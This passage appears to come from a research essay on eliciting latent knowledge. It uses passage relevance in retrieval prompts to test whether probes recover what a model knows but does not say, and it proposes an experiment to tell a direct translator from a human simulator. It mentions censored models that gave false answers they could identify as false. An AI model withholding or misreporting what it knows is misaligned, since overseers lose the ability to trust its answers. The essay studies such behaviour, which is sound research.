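| Utzon designed the Opera House | Relevant | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Utzon's design won the 1957 competition | Relevant | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| A lottery helped to pay for the Opera House | Near miss | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Bradfield oversaw the design of the Harbour Bridge | Near miss | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The Queen opened the Opera House in 1973 | Near miss | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
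| **K** | | 6/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |

The best external score is 4/6, so the hidden part is 2/6, a relative gap of 50%. The model would answer "yes" to all five passages, but that alone doesn't lower K. The "yes" score gets two pairs wrong because it ranks the competition passage below the lottery and bridge passages.

K can also be high when the top-scoring passage is wrong. If a prompt has one relevant passage and 29 near misses, and one near miss scores higher than the relevant passage, K is still 28/29, or 97%. K* is more useful for choosing a passage to answer from.

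A real test would take probe readings from the run that produces the answer, with all the passages in the prompt. It should also fit the external scores using the same labelled examples as the probe. Nobody appears to have done this for passages.

### Relevance as a test case

The main argument for testing elicitation methods on relevance is that people can check the results. They can train a probe on easy questions and score it on hard ones, which tests the strategy Christiano and colleagues wanted to rely on where no labels exist. They can also test the probe in new languages, where relevance probes have partly transferred, or on new datasets, as researchers have done for answerability. The failure arises in ordinary use, so nobody has to train a model to misbehave first. The prompt also shows exactly what information the model received.

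Confirming that a model was trained on a particular fact takes a great deal of work. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the training text of the OLMo 2 models to confirm which facts it contained. On rare facts, probes scored 84% and the models' behaviour 54%, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Without the search, a wrong answer could have meant that the fact was missing from the training text.

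The main argument against applying this gap to ELK is that ELK concerns questions whose answers nobody can label. In the vault example, people see a false picture and the model has information they lack, whereas in retrieval a patient reader has the same passages as the model and can find Utzon's name. A good relevance probe therefore shows that a reporter can reproduce judgments people can already make, which a human simulator could do equally well.

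The probe may have learned how annotators judge passages. They might accept passages that sound authoritative, or reject ones that answer the question correctly but only in passing. Christiano and colleagues raise the same worry about interpretability. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to mean "the diamond is there" may have found one that means "a human thinks the diamond is there".

Both arguments are sound, and together they make relevance tests more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method cannot find the right passage even with labels, a simple concept and the full evidence, there is little reason to trust it in ELK's vault scenario. Success would still leave the hard part of ELK untested. But researchers can use passages to study one piece of that hard part, which is whether a probe detects relevance or an annotator's opinion of it.

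### An experiment with mislabelled passages

The two possibilities make different predictions only where annotators are wrong. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect passages that annotators have graded quickly, and have specialists check each one carefully. Keep those where the annotators were clearly mistaken. They might have accepted "Sydney's most famous landmark was the work of John Bradfield", and rejected a passage on the Opera House's finances that mentions in passing that Utzon was its architect.
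2. Confirm that the model can use these passages correctly. With the names replaced by invented ones, it should answer from the passage about Utzon and abstain on the one about Bradfield. Otherwise a wrong probe reading might only mean that the model misunderstood the passage.
3. Train one probe on the annotators' labels, mistakes included. Train another on the corrected labels, and a third on corrected labels with the same number of mistakes added at random.
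4. Test all three on mislabelled passages from new questions.

The probe trained on corrected labels shows whether the hidden states contain the right judgment at all. If they do, the crucial result comes from the probe trained on the annotators' labels. On the new passages, a direct translator would match the specialists' labels despite the mistakes in its training, while a human simulator would match the annotators' labels. The probe trained on labels with random mistakes shows how much label errors hurt a probe when they follow no pattern it could learn.

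A probe that agreed with the specialists on 140 of 200 such passages would score 70%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could not explain the result. Comparing its score with those of the other two probes matters more than comparing it with 50%, because passages that mislead annotators are probably harder than average for any probe.

The mistakes must also follow a pattern. Researchers could check this by testing whether a classifier trained on the text alone predicts the annotators' mistakes on new questions. If it can't, the annotators have no detectable habits for a probe to copy, and a good result from the probe would prove little.

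Specialists' judgments are still human judgments, so a probe that matches them might be simulating a careful reader instead of a hurried one. Researchers could reduce this problem by constructing some passages so that their relevance follows from how they were made. For instance, a program could generate records of invented buildings and architects, along with questions about them. People would still know the right answers, so the experiment would show whether a probe avoids known human mistakes, but not whether it would reveal something that no human could discover.

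### Hidden, unused or merely present

Suppose a probe favours the Opera House passage while the model answers "John Bradfield". Three descriptions of the model's state are possible, and each requires different evidence.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model can use it. Finding the right answer among a model's likely next words is similarly weak evidence that the model can use it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama3-8B's top-ranked token matched the correct answer on 17.2% of questions, and that at least one of its top five tokens matched on 57.9%. But the paper counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer as a match, so "the" would match "Netherlands".

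Knowledge is unused if the model can act on it in other circumstances but did not in the case being studied. Answerability often fits this description, because adding one instruction made models abstain on questions they had been answering without support. To show that passage relevance also fits, researchers would have to find that a model that answered "John Bradfield" picks the right passage when asked about the same prompt, and that changing the relevance signal does not change its original answer.

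Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if internal scores rank the candidates better than any output score does. A model can also fail to use knowledge that is not hidden. The censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied gave false answers but could often identify them as false when asked, so their output probabilities contained the information.

Relevance probes alone show only that information is present. Some relevance-grading results suggest hidden knowledge, but they cannot establish it unless they are compared with the best available output scores.
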